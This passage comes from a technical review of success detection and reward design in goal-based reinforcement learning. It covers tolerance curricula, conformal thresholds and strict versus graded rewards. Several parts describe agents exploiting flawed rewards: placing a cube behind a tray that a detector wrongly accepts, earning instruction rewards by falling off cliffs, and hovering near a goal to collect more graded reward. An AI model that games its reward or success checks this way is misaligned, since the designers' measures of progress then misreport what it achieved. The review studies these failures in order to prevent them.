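Errors also affect how fast the agent learns, which in this model is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the reward, for a given success rate. If the agent succeeds 0.1% of the time, missing 5% of successes slows learning by about 3%, but accepting 5% of failures makes it about seven times slower. For an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time, the two effects are reversed. This suggests that Lin and colleagues are right about false positives when success is rare, which is when most agents need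 help, but not in general.

The analysis covers errors that occur at random, not ones that recur in the same scene. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of cubes inside the tray but always accepts a cube lying behind it. J for these two outcomes is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training favours putting the cube behind the tray. This can happen even when the average false positive rate is 1%.

### Choosing the tolerance

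The strictness of a distance test depends on its tolerance ε, which designers usually set by hand for each task. Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, require a motor's speed to stay within 0.001 of its target for ten steps, but in a maze they accept any position within 0.45 of the goal. Choi and colleagues also use a tolerance to count successes, although the theory behind their value function assumes exact goal states.

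A tight tolerance makes rewards rare, while a loose one gives the agent no reason to be precise. In a simulated reaching task, Lin and colleagues found that an agent trained with a 5 cm tolerance stopped improving once it got within 5 cm of the goal, while an agent trained on exact matches kept getting closer. Exact matching removes ε from training, but the experimenter still needs one to report a success rate. Lin and colleagues used values between 1 and 10 cm, depending on the task.

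A designer can also vary the tolerance during training. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the policy ε as an extra input, the kind of adjustable tolerance that reward-conditioned training would also allow. A simulated two-joint arm had to reach random points, and the researchers always tested it at ε = 0.02. They compared three ways of training:

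- always with ε = 0.02,
- with ε drawn at random from 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 for each episode, or
- with ε drawn more often from the values at which the arm's success rate was changing fastest.

Training with random tolerances made the arm clearly more precise than always training with a strict one, even though it practised the strict task less often. Choosing ε based on the arm's progress worked best, with the arm training mostly on loose tolerances for about the first 150,000 steps and almost only on the strictest one by the end. Fournier and colleagues point out that any movement that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one, which may be why the skill transfers well.

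Other methods tighten the tolerance directly. *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity* (2020) trains a simulated human arm to hit targets within 1.5 seconds. The targets start at 60 cm in diameter, shrink by 1 cm when the success rate is above 90%, and grow by 1 cm when it is below 70%. The researchers had found a fixed schedule very difficult to write in advance. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats each combination of goal position and tolerance as a separate task, and moves gradually from loose tolerances to strict ones. The method kept loose tolerances for goals inside walls, which the agent can approach but never reach.

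Adaptive tolerances would also help with an unreliable detector. If the success rate stays above 70% and the detector classifies one image per episode, more than 99% of its positive detections are correct, compared with 9% when success is very rare. This assumes the detector is equally accurate at every tolerance, which is doubtful, since telling 1 cm from 2 cm in an image is harder than telling 30 cm from 60 cm.

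### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A classifier or vision-language model outputs a score instead of a distance, so the user has to choose a cut-off. *VLAW* accepts an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, and checked this rule on 40 hand-labelled trajectories. A sample of 40 is enough to show a large improvement but too small to establish a low error rate. Even if all 40 had been failures and the rule had rejected every one, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

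*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose a threshold that a new pair of similar images will pass with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a user has 99 pairs of images that should count as similar. She computes a similarity score for each pair, sorts the pairs from most to least similar, and sets the threshold at the score of the 90th. If a new similar pair comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of passing. This is true even if the similarity score is bad, but a bad score will also let many dissimilar pairs through.

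Agrawal and colleagues use this method to define a set of states that a robot must avoid. The user supplies one image of an unwanted outcome, and the system turns it into a list of numbers z_c. With P for the network that keeps only the features relevant to failure, the set is

$$F = \{\, z : \text{sim}(P(z), P(z_c)) \ge c \,\}$$

where z represents the current situation, sim is the cosine similarity and c is the calibrated threshold. The system works as follows:

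1. Train a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will see after each action, on recorded trajectories.
2. Train P so that the similarity of two images reflects the distance between the real positions of the car or objects.
3. Choose c by conformal prediction, using pairs that the user regards as similar enough to count as failures.
4. Inside the world model, train a controller that avoids a randomly chosen image from the data, together with a value function that predicts how close the robot will come to it.
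5. During use, let the robot's normal controller act unless the value function predicts that its next action would make failure unavoidable. In that case, the avoiding controller takes over.

Agrawal and colleagues compared several versions on the simulated car. Balanced accuracy (in per cent) measures how well the value function separates safe from unsafe states, and the last column gives the share of trials in which the avoiding controller kept the car out of the forbidden region:

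| Version | Balanced accuracy | Safe trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed region, yes-or-no classifier | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| One fixed region, graded similarity | 94.6 | 90.4 |
| Any region, graded similarity | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Any region, similarity without P | 75.5 | 83.6 |

A system that accepts any image did about as well as one trained for a single region. The last row shows that the world model's own features were a poor measure of similarity.

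The user can change the size of the forbidden region without retraining. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold for radii of 30, 40 and 50 cm, the car's closest approach averaged 38, 48 and 57 cm. On a real arm that swept objects across a table, the objects came too close to the forbidden place in less than 2% of states. The researchers also trained fixed filters for two regions. Both filters missed a forbidden place between those regions, but the system recognised it.

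The guarantee covers only the similarity test. Agrawal and colleagues set the test to recognise at least 99.5% of similar pairs for the car, but the car still entered the forbidden region in about 8% of trials because the learned value function and controller also make errors. The guarantee is also an average over many pairs, so the test may work badly for a particular image. The system still depends on named variables, since training P required the true positions of the car or the pixel coordinates of the objects. The system also works only for images like those in the world model's training data.

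This calibration keeps the robot safe when the set is forbidden, because the detector then recognises nearly all members. For a goal set, it would only limit false negatives, which are the less important error. A user who wants few false positives should instead calibrate on failures and choose a threshold that at most a small share α of them pass. This takes at least 1/α − 1 labelled failures, which is 9,999 for the detector that rejects 99.99% of failures.

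Those failures also have to resemble the ones that the policy will produce. Training can change how the policy fails, as it did in Guan and colleagues' tray task. A threshold calibrated before training can therefore lose its guarantee during training, and the user would have to label new failures from the current policy.

### A strict or a graded boundary

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue for strictness in rewarding agents that follow written instructions. They tested such agents in three games, using a vision-language model to score how well each agent's behaviour matched the current instruction. Agents that received these graded scores as extra rewards did worse in every game than agents that didn't. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave a room, the agents with extra rewards earned some of them for falling off cliffs.

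Huang and colleagues replaced the graded score with a reward of 1 that the agent receives only once, when the score passes a conformal threshold. For one of their two reward models, this raised the agent's score by 151% in a grid world and by 14% in a survival game, but lowered it by 3.5% in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A strict reward gives little guidance when success is rare. When they also discounted rewards that came too often and added a bonus for exploring, the agent's score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to 0.267, compared with 0.176 for graded rewards with the same bonus.

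With a graded reward, an agent far from the goal can tell whether it is making progress. In Singh and colleagues' door task, a learned graded reward worked far better than the true all-or-nothing reward. Huang and colleagues accept that credit for partial success can help exploration, as long as it doesn't overstate the agent's progress.

Graded rewards cause trouble partly because they are added up over time. Suppose an image scores 0.9 when the cube is just off the mark and 1 when it is on the mark, and the episode ends on success. With γ = 0.98, an agent that keeps the cube just off the mark forever collects 0.9 × 50 = 45, while one that finishes the task collects 1. Giving the reward only once removes this incentive, as does scoring a trajectory by its best moment, which Hsu and colleagues do for reaching a target.

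The *AnySafe* experiments suggest that a designer can train the value function on graded similarity and let the user apply a strict threshold afterwards. On the single fixed region, this was about two percentage points less accurate than a yes-or-no classifier, but it let the user move the boundary without retraining. The same design should work for goal sets if the value function records the closest approach to the goal image, but it would still need a similarity measure unaffected by the arm.
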